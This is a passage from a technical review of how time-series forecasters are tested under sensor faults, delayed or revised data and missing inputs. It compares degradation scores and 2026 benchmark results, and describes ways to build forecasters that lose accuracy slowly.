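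The test requires two dates for every value, the date it describes and the date the provider published it. *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams* calls them the reference date and the report date. The tester also has to decide when an outcome counts as final, for example 60 days after the reference date, and apply the same rule throughout.

Cutting off today's version of a series at a past date removes later dates but keeps later corrections. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a study of inflation forecasting, calls this common practice "pseudo-real-time". In a genuine real-time test, the developer also refits the model at each date, using the version of the data available then. Electricity forecasters have a similar problem with weather forecasts, which are labelled with a start time earlier than the time they can be downloaded. *The Hidden Look-Ahead* (2026)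 argues that testers should select weather forecasts by publication time. Its literature review found no earlier study that had compared publication times with the closing times of electricity auctions.

Real delays and revisions vary more than those in a simple simulation. *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* describes a replay with several kinds of data. Signals from medical claims were three to five days late, with large but regular revisions. A survey was two days late and hardly ever changed. Reported case rates were only one day late, but their revisions were frequent and unpredictable. According to *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators*, the first figures from claims data had a median error of more than 10% and typically took about 30 days to come within 5% of their final values.

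Early figures can also be consistently too high or too low, and the direction of the error can change. In June 2020, the first figures in one claims signal were too high in Arizona and too low in New York. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* reports that early figures for flu in the US tend to be too low at the start of the season and too high towards the end. A forecaster that treats early figures as final may predict a lower, later peak and then a longer epidemic. Adding random noise to the final figures would not reproduce this pattern of errors.

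Testing on final data alone gives the forecaster information that nobody had at the time, which is a form of leakage. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) examines a comparison between forecasts that Google made after the event and live forecasts from an ensemble run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Unreliable early data had clearly misled the CDC ensemble in places such as Washington DC and Puerto Rico, while Google's model could use the corrected figures. To look for leakage, the paper sorts the forecasts into five groups by how much the latest data point was later revised, and compares the two systems' errors within each group. Any advantage that Google's model gained from corrected data should be largest in the group with the largest revisions.

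Leakage makes a comparison unreliable, but it doesn't prove that the model is bad. A revised version of Google's model later competed in real time during the 2025/26 season and ranked first for all three diseases in the contest.

Final data are still useful for idealised questions. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* deliberately used final data to find out how well models could predict hospital admissions if such data were available immediately. The forecast error measured this way is the clean error in a paired test.

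The training data for pretrained forecasters may include the final figures for the test period. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) examines how much this possible exposure changes what apparent gains in accuracy mean. Testing only on dates after the model's release avoids this problem but leaves a short test period.

Replay covers only the faults that occurred, at the severities they had, and readings that never arrived have no clean version to compare with. The two methods work well together because a simulated sweep gives the degradation curve, and the tester can then check whether the errors from a few recorded outages fall near it. Windmann and colleagues also say that their simulated scores need validation against recorded faults from the system in question.

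### The scores and their values in the worked example

At a single severity s, the tester can report the degradation ratio E(s) / E(0), the excess loss L(s) or the absolute increase E(s) − E(0). The table gives all three for the forecaster that treats a reading d hours late as fresh. The forecaster's errors follow from the earlier formulas for the series, and its fallback, the long-run average, has an error of 1 at every delay.

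| Hours late | Fault-time error | Degradation ratio | Absolute increase | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 1.9 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 3.3 | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 5.0 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 1.04 | 5.4 | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 12 | 1.35 | 7.1 | 1.16 | 0.42 |

Other scores reduce a whole curve, or several curves, to one number. The averages in the next table give equal weight to each whole hour of delay from 1 to 12.

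| Score | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average degradation ratio | average of E(d) / E(0) | 4.9 |
| Average absolute increase | average of E(d) − E(0) | 0.75 |
| Average excess loss | average of L(d) | 0.20 |
| Steepest step | largest L(d + 1) − L(d) | 0.043, from 6 to 7 hours |
| Breakdown severity | smallest d with E(d) > B(d) | 7 hours |

The steepest step depends on whether the tester uses excess loss or raw error. Raw error rises fastest in the first hour, by 0.16, but 0.15 of that is unavoidable. Excess loss, the model's own contribution to the error, rises fastest between six and seven hours.

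The worst-scenario score compares kinds of fault. Windmann and colleagues average the degradation ratio over severity for each kind of fault k and take the largest result:

worst-scenario ratio = max over k of [ average of E_k(s) / E(0) ]

Suppose the second fault in the example is random noise added to the latest reading, with a standard deviation anywhere from 0 to 1. The model multiplies the reading by 0.9, so noise of variance v adds 0.81v to the squared error. The average of v over this range is ⅓, which gives an average squared error of 0.46 and a ratio of 2.4. Delay has an average ratio of 4.9, so it is the worst scenario.

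### How the scores can mislead

**Ratios penalize models that are accurate on clean inputs.** On Windmann and colleagues' road-traffic data, the neural network PatchTST had a worst-scenario ratio of 1.68, compared with 1.21 for a forecast that repeats the previous day. But PatchTST's worst-scenario error was 0.76, about half the simple forecast's 1.54. The simple forecast had the lower ratio because its clean error was already high, at 1.27. In Zhao and colleagues' results, error increased by 21 for the network N-BEATS and by 23 for FEDformer. N-BEATS still had the higher ratio, 55 compared with 23, because its clean error was less than half as large.

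The absolute increase has the opposite weakness, since a forecaster that was already poor may have little accuracy left to lose. It also depends on the units and variability of the series, so it is hard to average across datasets.

Excess loss can be above zero even without a fault. A mediocre model might have an error of 0.30 on clean data where 0.19 is achievable, and this ordinary inaccuracy could account for part of its excess loss at every delay. Subtracting L(0) leaves the change in excess loss from the clean case.

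**A mean ratio can hide rare, large increases in error.** If all forecasts have equal clean errors, a mean ratio of 2 could come from every error doubling, or from one in ten rising to 11 times its clean value while the rest stay the same (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 11 = 2). An operator might accept the first case but not the second. High percentiles of the increase would distinguish the two cases.

The median alone is no better. Zhao and colleagues rank models by their median rise in error because a few extreme cases dominate the mean. In their ranking, a forecast that repeats the last value is the fourth most robust of 21 models. Two of the four kinds of fault typically left its error unchanged, but the other two typically raised it more than twentyfold, and its mean ratio was 106.

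Averaging the errors across windows before taking their ratio, as Windmann and colleagues do, prevents windows with tiny clean errors from dominating the score. Suppose two windows have clean errors of 0.01 and 1.99, and a fault adds 1 to each. The average error doubles, from 1 to 2. Taking the ratio for each window first gives 101 and about 1.5, which average about 51.

Meyer and colleagues combine ratios from different datasets using the geometric mean, in which a halving and a doubling cancel. It also reduces the effect of extreme results. When three-quarters of the readings were missing at random points, t0's error rose by an average factor of 1.56 across twelve tasks. The factor was 6.5 for one task, a series of COVID-19 deaths, so the other eleven averaged only about 1.37.

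**The scores depend on which severities are tested and how they are weighted.** If the delay test in the worked example had covered only one and two hours, its average ratio would have been 2.2, and noise would have been the worst scenario. When Windmann and colleagues repeated their test with more weight on mild faults, the model with the lowest worst-scenario error on the traffic data changed from ModernTCN, another network, to PatchTST. An operator with fault logs can use the observed frequencies as weights. Without logs, publishing the whole curve is better than relying on one average.

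"Worst scenario" can sound more severe than it is, because Windmann and colleagues average over severity before taking the maximum across faults. In the worked example, the average is 4.9, although the ratio at 12 hours is 7.1. The score also uses each model's own worst fault, so it may compare models under different faults. For a decision about one particular fault, Windmann and colleagues recommend comparing the models' errors under that fault.

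Taking a maximum also biases the result upward. If eight kinds of fault all had a true ratio of 1.20, and the estimates had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the largest estimate would average 1.27.

**Coarse grids can hide abrupt failure.** Two forecasters could have the same excess loss at 6 hours and the same higher value at 12, but get there differently. One gets worse by 0.1 every hour, while the other stays level until hour 8, jumps by 0.6 before hour 9 and then stays level again. A test at only 6 and 12 hours would give identical results for both. A coarse grid can also overstate breakdown severity. In the worked example, a test at only 0, 6, 12 and 24 hours would first show the model losing to the fallback at 12 hours, five hours past the actual breakdown point.

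A tester can start with a coarse grid of severities, find the interval with the largest rise in excess loss, and test its midpoint. Repeating this on the half with the larger rise narrows down where a jump occurs without testing every severity. But this method could miss a peak between two harmless severities. For example, a grid with only 0 and 24 hours would miss the effect of a 12-hour clock error on a daily cycle. It also helps to test just above and below any limits in the software, such as the age at which it discards a reading.

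### Uncertainty from windows, fault draws and training

Every score needs a confidence interval because it comes from a finite test. The usual method is the bootstrap, in which the tester draws windows at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, and then recomputes the score. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each window's clean and faulty errors must be drawn together to keep the benefit of pairing.

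Overlapping windows make such intervals too narrow. In Windmann and colleagues' traffic data, the test period is about 3,500 hours, so their 10,000 draws use each window about three times on average. Two windows an hour apart share 95 of their 96 hours of input. Windmann and colleagues' interval for PatchTST's worst-scenario error, 0.751 to 0.767, describes variation within that pool of windows, and another five months of traffic could easily give a result outside it.

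In the worked example, if the noise is normally distributed, the long-run average's squared errors at times k hours apart have a correlation of 0.81^k. A thousand consecutive hourly windows then contain about as much information on the average error as 105 independent ones, and an interval calculated as if they were independent is about a third of the proper width. Resampling whole blocks, such as weeks, largely corrects this. For replayed outages, each outage should be one block, because 200 forecasts made during one failure are evidence about only one failure.

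Breakdown severity needs an interval too. In the example, the model's error is 0.85 at five hours, 0.95 at six, 1.04 at seven and 1.11 at eight. If the difference from the fallback has a standard error of 0.05, a tester can be fairly sure that the model is better than the fallback at five hours and worse at eight, but not which is better at six or seven. The tester would therefore report a breakdown severity between six and eight hours.

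The random parts of the faults also make the scores vary somewhat. When Windmann and colleagues redrew both the windows and the faults, worst-scenario ratios on the Beijing data changed by 0.04 on average and by 0.11 at most. The identity of the worst fault was less stable, changing for three of the seven models in at least one redraw.

Retraining can change the worst-scenario ratio far more than the clean error. Windmann and colleagues repeated training and model selection with three random seeds, the numbers that set a program's random choices. For PatchTST on the Beijing data, the worst-scenario ratios were 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35, while the clean error stayed between 0.330 and 0.338. They then compared 14 versions from the second seed whose clean validation errors were within 3% of the best. The four that had both a larger internal size and a high learning rate were especially sensitive to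 single spikes, with an average ratio of 2.39, compared with 1.33 for the other ten. Selection on clean data had picked one of these four almost by chance.

Such cases were rare. The ratio varied by less than 0.12 across seeds for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. But an interval over windows describes only one trained model, so it could not have revealed the exception. Three seeds are too few for a useful interval across seeds. The standard formula gives PatchTST's average ratio a 95% interval from −0.9 to 5.1, which includes impossible negative values. Listing the result for every seed is more informative.

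A claim about a type of model has to account for variation between seeds, but an operator who has already chosen a trained model can test that model alone. The operator has to repeat the fault test after every retraining, because a new version with the same error on clean inputs may be much more fragile.

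## What tests of current forecasters have found

Three groups published fault tests of current forecasters in 2026. Windmann and colleagues released SensorFault-Bench in May, Zhao and colleagues released TS-Fault in June, and Meyer and colleagues tested their t0 model alongside two competitors in September. The results seem to conflict. Chronos-2, a pretrained forecaster from Amazon, lost the least accuracy of the three models in the September test but the most of seven models on two of the SensorFault-Bench datasets. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the faults tested and the scores used.

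### SensorFault-Bench: eight sensor faults, one at a time

SensorFault-Bench gives every forecaster 96 hours of readings. On two datasets, the forecaster predicts a single series six hours ahead. In one, it predicts fine-particle pollution at a station in Beijing from 12 input series, and in the other, it predicts the power output of a Scottish wind turbine from 65. On the other two datasets, ETTh1 and Traffic, it predicts all the input series 96 hours ahead. ETTh1 has seven series from an electricity transformer, and Traffic has 862 series of lane occupancy from freeway sensors around San Francisco.

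| Class | Fault | Effect at full severity |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Drift | Adds 0.75 standard deviations to every reading |
| Value | Attenuation | Shrinks departures from the average to a quarter |
| Value | Noise | Adds random noise of one standard deviation |
| Value | Spike | Adds 7.5 standard deviations to one reading |
| Timing | Stretch | Replays half the window at a fifth of the speed |
| Timing | Compression | Replays half the window at ten times the speed, repeating the final value if the data run out |
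| Availability | Stuck sensor | Repeats one reading for the rest of the window |
| Availability | Missing data | Fills a gap of half the window with the last value before it |

Missing data affects every input series at once. The other seven faults affect a random selection of series, which grows from one at the mildest severities to half of them at full severity.

Windmann and colleagues trained five models on each dataset: DLinear (a linear model), GRU (a recurrent network, which processes the history one step at a time), ModernTCN (a convolutional network), TSMixer (a fully connected network) and PatchTST (a transformer). They also ran Chronos-2 without training it on these datasets, and a baseline that repeats either the last value or the previous day. Each cell below gives a forecaster's error on clean inputs, then its error under the input fault that raised its error most, averaged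 over severities. Both are mean squared errors in units of the series' variance.

| Forecaster | Beijing air | Wind turbine | ETTh1 | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.329, 0.536 | 0.340, 0.428 | 0.438, 0.548 | 0.684, 0.806 |
| GRU | 0.281, 0.352 | 0.346, 0.368 | 0.664, 0.707 | 0.726, 0.932 |
| ModernTCN | 0.301, 0.452 | 0.336, 0.397 | 0.462, 0.562 | 0.575, 0.728 |
| TSMixer | 0.359, 0.414 | 0.353, 0.443 | 0.475, 0.555 | 0.631, 0.814 |
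| PatchTST | 0.338, 0.465 | 0.354, 0.426 | 0.431, 0.566 | 0.453, 0.759 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.349, 0.429 | 0.401, 0.466 | 0.496, 0.718 | 0.602, 1.150 |
| Simple repeat | 0.353, 0.477 | 0.389, 0.514 | 0.634, 0.817 | 1.270, 1.537 |

The forecaster with the lowest clean error also had the lowest fault-time error on only one of the four datasets, Beijing. On the other three, a developer who chose by clean error would have lost little accuracy during faults. The chosen model's fault-time error was 8% above the lowest for the wind turbine, 3% for ETTh1 and 4% for Traffic.

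The more robust model can have the higher average error if faults are rare. On Traffic, ModernTCN's error with missing data is 0.031 lower than PatchTST's, but its clean error is 0.122 higher, so its average error would be lower only if data were missing more than about 80% of the time. On ETTh1, DLinear and PatchTST are closer on clean data, and DLinear would be the better choice if sensors were stuck more than 28% of the time.

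Clean error also predicts the rest of the ranking fairly well on three datasets. Across the seven forecasters, the rank correlation between clean and worst-fault error is 0.71 for both the wind turbine and Traffic, and 0.64 for ETTh1. For Beijing it is only 0.11, because DLinear falls from third place to last and TSMixer rises from last to second. DLinear's error under noise is 0.536, compared with 0.477 for repeating the last value. This is the only case in the table where a forecaster's worst error is higher than the error from repeating the last value.

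The task largely determines which fault does the most harm. Value faults, especially noise, usually did the most damage on the two single-series tasks, while stuck or missing sensors did the most on ETTh1 and Traffic. Windmann and colleagues also ran a version of the ETTh1 task in which the forecasters predicted only the oil temperature 96 hours ahead, instead of all seven series. The worst fault then changed from a stuck or missing sensor to noise or attenuation for every forecaster.

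Shortening the horizon to six hours hardly changed which class of fault was worst, but it greatly raised the ratio of error with faulty inputs to error with clean ones. For oil temperature, the worst fault multiplied error by 5.6 to 7.5 at six hours ahead and by 1.4 to 2.0 at 96 hours. Errors under the fault were lower at six hours (0.11 to 0.16) than at 96 hours (0.18 to 0.26), and the six-hour ratios were high only because errors with clean inputs were so small, at about 0.02.

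On the two single-series datasets, Chronos-2 had the second-lowest degradation ratios of the seven forecasters, but it was no more accurate than repeating the last value. On ETTh1 and Traffic, its errors on clean inputs were reasonable, but stuck sensors multiplied them by 1.45 and 1.91, the largest ratios of any forecaster on those datasets. Value faults multiplied them by at most 1.15.

Comparing models sets a lower limit on excess loss, although the benchmark does not estimate achievable error. ModernTCN's error on Traffic was at most 0.728 under any of the eight faults, so the achievable error with stuck sensors is no higher than that. Chronos-2's error of 1.150 with stuck sensors therefore includes at least 0.42 of excess loss. ModernTCN had the advantage of training on the dataset, so part of this gap may reflect Chronos-2's ordinary inaccuracy rather than sensitivity to faults.

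Severe outages account for much of Chronos-2's poor performance. When Windmann and colleagues gave more weight to mild faults, its ratio on Traffic fell from 1.91 to 1.38, nearly identical to PatchTST's.

### TS-Fault: larger and more elaborate faults

Zhao and colleagues tested 21 forecasters on six datasets: four sets of transformer readings, including ETTh1, 321 series of electricity load, and 21 weather variables. Each forecaster receives 336 readings and predicts the next 96. There are four types of fault, which the benchmark calls modes:

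- A time-warped shock adds a spike, a decaying burst or a brief shift to the history, then moves or stretches it in time.
- A dependency-fracture shock adds one event to several related series, but with the wrong timing, size or sign in some of them. Each series still looks plausible by itself.
- Regime-transition missingness gives a series a new trend, seasonal cycle and noise level from a chosen moment onward, and deletes blocks of readings around the change.
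- A cascading failure makes one or more sensors drift, saturate, lose resolution or stick. The resulting error then spreads to related series after a delay, and some of their readings disappear.

The median rise in error varied widely between modes. It was about 18,000% for regime transitions and 1,400% for cascades, but 3.7% for time-warped shocks and 0.1% for dependency fractures. Zhao and colleagues counted 884 catastrophic failures, which they define as tenfold increases in error. Of these, 537 came from regime transitions and 347 from cascades.

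The table shows ten of the forecasters. Zhao and colleagues used the pretrained models TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai as released. This Chronos is an earlier model than Chronos-2. The degradation ratio is the average of the ratios for the six datasets.

| Forecaster | Clean error | Fault-time error | Degradation ratio | Robustness rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 21.6 | 55 | 7 |
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 162.7 | 555 | 18 |
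| iTransformer | 0.529 | 83.2 | 272 | 21 |
| PatchTST | 0.551 | 86.6 | 263 | 14 |
| Chronos | 0.613 | 165.6 | 512 | 17 |
| GRU | 0.680 | 0.78 | 1.14 | 3 |
| Moirai | 0.682 | 153.1 | 366 | 10 |
| LSTM | 0.733 | 0.78 | 1.07 | 2 |
| TCN | 0.874 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1 |
| Last value | 1.238 | 129.5 | 106 | 4 |

The robustness ranks use the median rise in error, which can hide large failures, as it did for the last-value forecast. TCN, a convolutional network, ranks above GRU despite a much higher ratio. Half the settings involve shocks or dependency fractures, which barely affect any forecaster, so the median falls near the boundary between the mild and severe settings.

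The severe faults are very large. The median regime transition multiplied the error of the last-value forecast, which repeats the last reading, by about 275. That forecast's error on clean data is 1.24, so the fault must have moved the last reading by roughly √(274 × 1.24), or 18. If the errors are in units of each series' variance, as is usual with these datasets, that is 18 standard deviations. In a live system, a simple range check would probably catch such a reading before it reached the model.

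At the mildest severity, the average error during faults was 12.2 for the last-value forecast, 7.9 for PatchTST and 2.5 for N-BEATS. A forecast of the long-run average would have an error of about 1 in the same units. Only GRU and LSTM stayed below that, at 0.76 and 0.77, so the breakdown severity of most of the forecasters was probably below the mildest level tested.

### Are accurate forecasters more fragile?

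Zhao and colleagues conclude that forecasters that are more accurate on clean inputs tend to be more fragile, and that choosing a forecaster by its clean error could therefore be worse than choosing at random when severe faults dominate. Their main evidence is a rank correlation of −0.544 between clean accuracy and robustness across the 21 forecasters.

TS-Fault's scoring of its two severe modes, regime transitions and cascades, favours forecasters that respond weakly to their inputs. A regime transition rewrites the history as though the process had changed, but forecasts are still scored against the original series, so a forecaster that continues the new trend gets a large forecast error for following the evidence in its input. Cascades have a similar problem. Zhao and colleagues describe the error in a cascade as shifting the actual state of the related series, but the outcomes for those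 series do not shift.

Suppose a series jumps by 10 units just before the forecast. If a sensor fault caused the jump, a forecaster that follows it has an extra squared error of 100, and one that ignores it has none. If the process really changed, the two errors are swapped. A forecaster that moves halfway has an extra squared error of 25 in either case, which is the lowest average if the two causes are equally likely. TS-Fault includes only false jumps, so ignoring every jump gives the best score. Its modes are valid tests of how a forecaster copes with false signals, but they need a companion set in which the change is real and later values follow it.

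The jumps barely affect GRU and LSTM. Both networks compute their forecasts from internal values that always stay between −1 and 1, so even an enormous reading can change their output only by a limited amount. Zhao and colleagues offer a related explanation, that recurrent networks smooth out faults. PatchTST, by contrast, usually rescales each history by its mean and spread and then restores them in the forecast, so a false shift in level passes into the output.

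This limited response may come with lower accuracy. GRU's clean error in TS-Fault is 51% higher than that of N-BEATS, the most accurate of the 21. On ETTh1 in SensorFault-Bench, GRU again has the lowest degradation ratio, at 1.06, but its clean error of 0.664 is higher than PatchTST's error under its worst fault, 0.566. PatchTST is therefore more accurate on that dataset with or without faults. However, GRU was the most accurate forecaster on the Beijing data, so low degradation doesn't always mean poor accuracy.

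If faults as large as TS-Fault's got past the data checks, robustness would matter much more than these differences in clean error. N-BEATS's error is 0.23 lower than GRU's on clean data but 20.8 higher during faults, so GRU would have the lower average error if faults were present more than 1.1% of the time.

The ratios exaggerate the fragility of accurate models. TimesFM's average ratio is 555, but it would be 248 without the electricity-load data, where its ratio is 2,090. The last-value forecast has a ratio of 85 on that dataset, yet TimesFM's fault-time error is only 25% higher. The ratios differ so much because TimesFM's clean error is about 0.10 and the last-value forecast's is about 2.0. Zhao and colleagues point out that the three pretrained models also have the largest absolute rises in error, so their poor results do not depend on the ratio alone.

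The overall pattern disappears when fault-time error replaces the percentage rise. Across all 21 forecasters, the rank correlation between clean and fault-time error is 0.05, so clean accuracy barely predicts accuracy during these faults. The four statistical methods, such as repeating the last value, affect this figure considerably because their errors are high both with and without faults. Among the other 17 forecasters the correlation is −0.40, which suggests that models more accurate on clean inputs do worse during faults, but a correlation of that size would arise by chance more than 10% of the time among 17 unrelated forecasters.

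Zhao and colleagues also overstate the pattern. They write that N-BEATS and other leaders in clean accuracy fall to the bottom of the robustness ranking, but N-BEATS ranks seventh of 21 in their table, and only GRU, LSTM and TCN have lower errors during faults. They say the three pretrained models have the best clean accuracy in the table, but these models rank second, 11th and 13th.

For milder faults, the two benchmarks largely agree. In TS-Fault, the rank correlation between clean and fault-time error is 0.93 for time-warped shocks and 0.95 for dependency fractures. Clean error therefore seems to be a useful first guide when faults are moderate, but developers need to test separately for very large false signals, where it is a poor guide.

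### Gaps that the model can recognise

Meyer and colleagues deleted readings, either at scattered points or in contiguous blocks, from the histories of 12 tasks in GIFT-Eval, a standard benchmark for pretrained forecasters. They compared t0-alpha, a smaller version of t0, with Chronos-2 and TiRex, another pretrained model, using the same deletions for all three. The table shows each model's continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) with gaps divided by its score on the complete history, averaged over the tasks.

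| Gaps | Model | 10% missing | 25% missing | 50% missing | 75% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Chronos-2 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.27 |
| Scattered | TiRex | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.32 | 1.50 |
| Scattered | t0-alpha | 1.12 | 1.18 | 1.31 | 1.56 |
| Blocks | Chronos-2 | 1.03 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| Blocks | TiRex | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Blocks | t0-alpha | 1.03 | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.42 |

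Differences in clean accuracy probably distort these ratios much less than they distort the ratios in TS-Fault, because the three models' clean scores on the full GIFT-Eval benchmark are within 2% of one another.

Scattered gaps reduced accuracy more than blocks of missing readings for every model at every rate, which Meyer and colleagues had not expected. They attribute this to how the models process a series. t0 splits the history into patches of 32 readings and processes each patch as a unit. If 10% of readings are missing at random, a patch has about a 3% chance (0.9³²) of being complete, whereas about 90% of patches are complete if the same number are missing in one block.

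This result does not show that live outages are mild, because blocks removed at random positions often leave the newest readings intact, as with the 12-hour gap in the worked example.

In another experiment, Meyer and colleagues kept only the most recent readings in each history. Losing the older ones often raised error only slightly on these tasks. With 1,024 readings, t0-alpha's error was within 5% of its error with the longest history, which is up to 8,192 readings. With only 64, error rose by 42% for hourly series but by just 3.7% for daily and slower series, because 64 days contain several weekly cycles, while 64 hours contain fewer than three daily cycles.

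On a 182-point series of COVID-19 deaths, accuracy depended heavily on which readings remained. Deleting three-quarters of the points at random, which left about 45, multiplied error by 6.5 for t0-alpha, 5.7 for TiRex and 4.4 for Chronos-2. But when t0-alpha received only the latest 64 points, with no gaps, its error was 22% lower than with the full history, apparently because the early months of the pandemic were misleading.

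None of these results shows whether the forecasters state their uncertainty correctly during a fault. Windmann et al. and Zhao et al. score single-number forecasts. CRPS takes the width of the forecast distribution into account but combines it with accuracy in one figure. On complete histories from the same 12 tasks, t0-alpha's 80% ranges contained 79.8% of outcomes and Chronos-2's contained 74.4%, so Chronos-2's ranges were somewhat too narrow even without missing readings.

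### Why Chronos-2 looks robust in one test and fragile in another

Chronos-2 degraded least with missing readings in the tests by Meyer and colleagues and most with stuck sensors on ETTh1 and Traffic in SensorFault-Bench. One reason is that the two tests present lost data differently. *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes a marker that the model receives for each missing value. Meyer and colleagues deleted readings openly, so the marker was available. In SensorFault-Bench, a stuck sensor repeats an old value, and nothing identifies the repeats as false.

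A road sensor might report the same occupancy for many hours, with nothing marking a fault, because it has failed or, less plausibly, because traffic has not changed. A model trained on the Traffic data can learn that long constant stretches are rare there, but Chronos-2 was not trained on that dataset, so it has to infer what is normal from the 96 hours it receives. Windmann and colleagues suggest that this may explain Chronos-2's loss of accuracy, and propose testing whether an explicit fault marker restores it.

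Chronos-2 also had more information available in the test with missing readings. Meyer and colleagues had it forecast related series together, so it could use readings from one series to partly make up for those missing from another. They attribute part of its lead to this.

The use of different scores adds to the apparent contradiction. Doubling every forecast error quadruples the squared error used by SensorFault-Bench but only doubles CRPS, provided the whole forecast distribution scales in the same way. On that assumption, Chronos-2's squared-error ratios of 1.45 and 1.91 correspond to CRPS ratios of about 1.20 and 1.38, close to its 1.27 with three-quarters of readings missing. The comparison is rough because real errors do not all grow equally. SensorFault-Bench also reports the worst of eight faults on each dataset, while Meyer and colleagues average one kind of fault over 12 tasks.

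The way an operator's software handles gaps may therefore matter as much as the choice of model. Chronos-2 did well when missing values were marked as missing, and software can reproduce that condition by passing the markers on to the model.

### Losing or misaligning a whole input

Meyer and colleagues also measured the effect of losing entire inputs. They ran t0-alpha on 30 forecasting tasks, with and without the inputs whose future values are known in advance, such as planned promotions. Without those inputs, its skill score, the percentage improvement over a seasonal repeat forecast, fell from 43.0 to 36.7, which is equivalent to an average rise in error of about 11%.

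Results varied widely around the average. Supplying inputs such as promotions, holidays and opening days reduced error by 43% for daily sales at a German drugstore chain. But t0-alpha did better without the extra inputs in 11 of the 30 tasks, and weather inputs raised its error by 15% on one electricity series. Losing an input that the model uses badly can therefore improve the forecast, so how much error rises during a fault depends partly on how well the model used the input before the fault.

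A misaligned input can increase error as much as a missing one. In the German electricity-price test, supplying the two input forecasts reduced t0-alpha's error by 51%, so losing both roughly doubles it. The 16-hour shift had about the same effect. An operator would probably notice two missing inputs sooner than a wrong time offset, because the shifted values still look like those of a normal day.

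Ansari and colleagues used Chronos-2 to predict river flow in 1,582 German catchments, without training it on river data. Its median Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency was 0.68 with recorded weather as an input and 0.15 with only past river flow. The median catchment's mean squared error therefore rose from 32% to 85% of the variance in flow, a 2.7-fold increase. Even without weather data, the forecast was slightly better than predicting each river's average flow, so by that standard the model had not failed completely.

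The river comparison removes all weather information at once, so it measures only the endpoint of a degradation curve. Some of the loss it measures is unavoidable, since no model can predict the effect of rain it has no information about. A specialised group of LSTM networks with weather inputs scored 0.90, so Chronos-2 without further training was already well short of the best performance on complete data.

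Losing an input should also change the forecaster's stated uncertainty. Ansari and colleagues show sales forecasts for a shop that closes for an extended period. Chronos-2 gives a narrow forecast range during the closure when it receives an input recording whether the shop is open, and a much wider range without that input. The range changes in the right direction, but a single example is not enough to establish whether the wider range has the right width.

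In weather forecasting, the comparable experiment withholds one kind of observation and measures the change in forecast error. When ECMWF withheld aircraft data from its physics-based system, wind errors rose by up to 13%. That system combines observations with its own short-range forecast, so when one source is missing, the remaining information has more influence. ECMWF's AI-DOP forecasts directly from observations, and any ability to compensate for a lost source must come from its training, so the 13% figure cannot be assumed to apply to it.

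AI-DOP takes in 13 kinds of observation, including measurements from five types of satellite sounder, surface stations, ships, weather balloons and aircraft. Testing the loss of each kind and each pair of kinds would take 91 experiments. ECMWF already archives the prototype's forecasts with the observations, and runs one version on a grid of about 100 km and another on a grid of about 30 km. A tester could run all 91 experiments on the coarser version and repeat those with the largest drops in accuracy on the finer version. Each experiment would also need a reference model, retrained without the same observations, to measure how much of the drop in accuracy was unavoidable.

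## Building forecasters that lose accuracy slowly

When an input fails, a developer can reduce only the excess loss, because no model can get below the achievable error. Some methods repair the data before it reaches the model. Others change the training data, the way the model combines its inputs, or the weights it uses when an input is missing. Most of these methods work only if the software can identify which values are missing. Values that are present but wrong need different methods, and the evidence for those is weaker.

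### Filling gaps before forecasting

The simplest repair is to fill in the missing value with an estimate and leave the model unchanged. Wind-power forecasters usually carry the last reading forward, which needs no training and almost no computing time but assumes the quantity has barely changed since that reading.

The errors of a last-value forecast show how quickly the assumption fails. For a 100 MW wind plant in northern New York, Stratigakos and Andrianesis report a root mean squared error of 3.51% at 15 minutes ahead, 9.91% at one hour, 15.51% at two hours and 23.83% at four. Filling a gap with the last reading produces the same typical error, because it also uses an old reading in place of a newer one. The typical error in the model's input is therefore nearly seven times as large after a four-hour outage as after a 15-minute one.

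More elaborate methods estimate the missing value from inputs that did arrive, such as the output of neighbouring plants. Iterative versions fit extra models after the gap appears, which Stratigakos and Andrianesis consider too slow for near-real-time forecasts. A forecaster trained only on complete data gives any estimate the same weight as a real reading. It should rely more on its other inputs during a long outage, but the data it receives cont
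ains no sign of the outage.

### Marking gaps and including them in training

A developer can instead replace each missing value with a constant, usually zero, and add a flag that is 1 when the value is missing and 0 otherwise. The choice of constant matters little. Gauch and colleagues let their river model learn the constant during training and found no meaningful improvement over zero.

The flag works only if the training data contain gaps. In ordinary training, each adjustment to a first-layer weight is proportional to the input it multiplies. If a flag is 0 throughout training, its weights keep their random starting values, and the first real outage adds an arbitrary signal to the network. Developers therefore delete inputs at random during training, a practice called input dropout. In a 2026 poster, Gauch and colleagues stress that all of their methods require missing inputs during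 training.

In *Structured Latent Space Modeling over Multi-Scale Temporal Patches for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, Chen, Yi and Yiu (2026) tested how much this training helps. They set random blocks covering 10% to 50% of the input history to zero, in every series of an electricity-transformer dataset at once. A model trained on complete histories lost the most accuracy at the shortest forecast horizon. Models trained with the same share of blocks zeroed avoided most of the loss. Chen and colleagues attribute the robustness to penalties that keep the model's internal representation smooth and consistent, but the experiment did not include a model without those penalties.

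The gaps used in training should resemble those the model will meet in service. If training deletes each day of a weather product independently with a probability of 10%, the chance that the latest seven days are all missing is one in ten million, so the model gets practically no training examples of a week-long outage. Gauch and colleagues also deleted whole products from the full 365-day history, again with a probability of 10%. If the deletions were independent, about 27% of training examples lacked at least one of the three products, and about 3% had only one left.

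Random dropout also removes any link between the gaps and the outcome. This lowers accuracy somewhat where that link is real and stable, as with the rain gauge that fails in storms.

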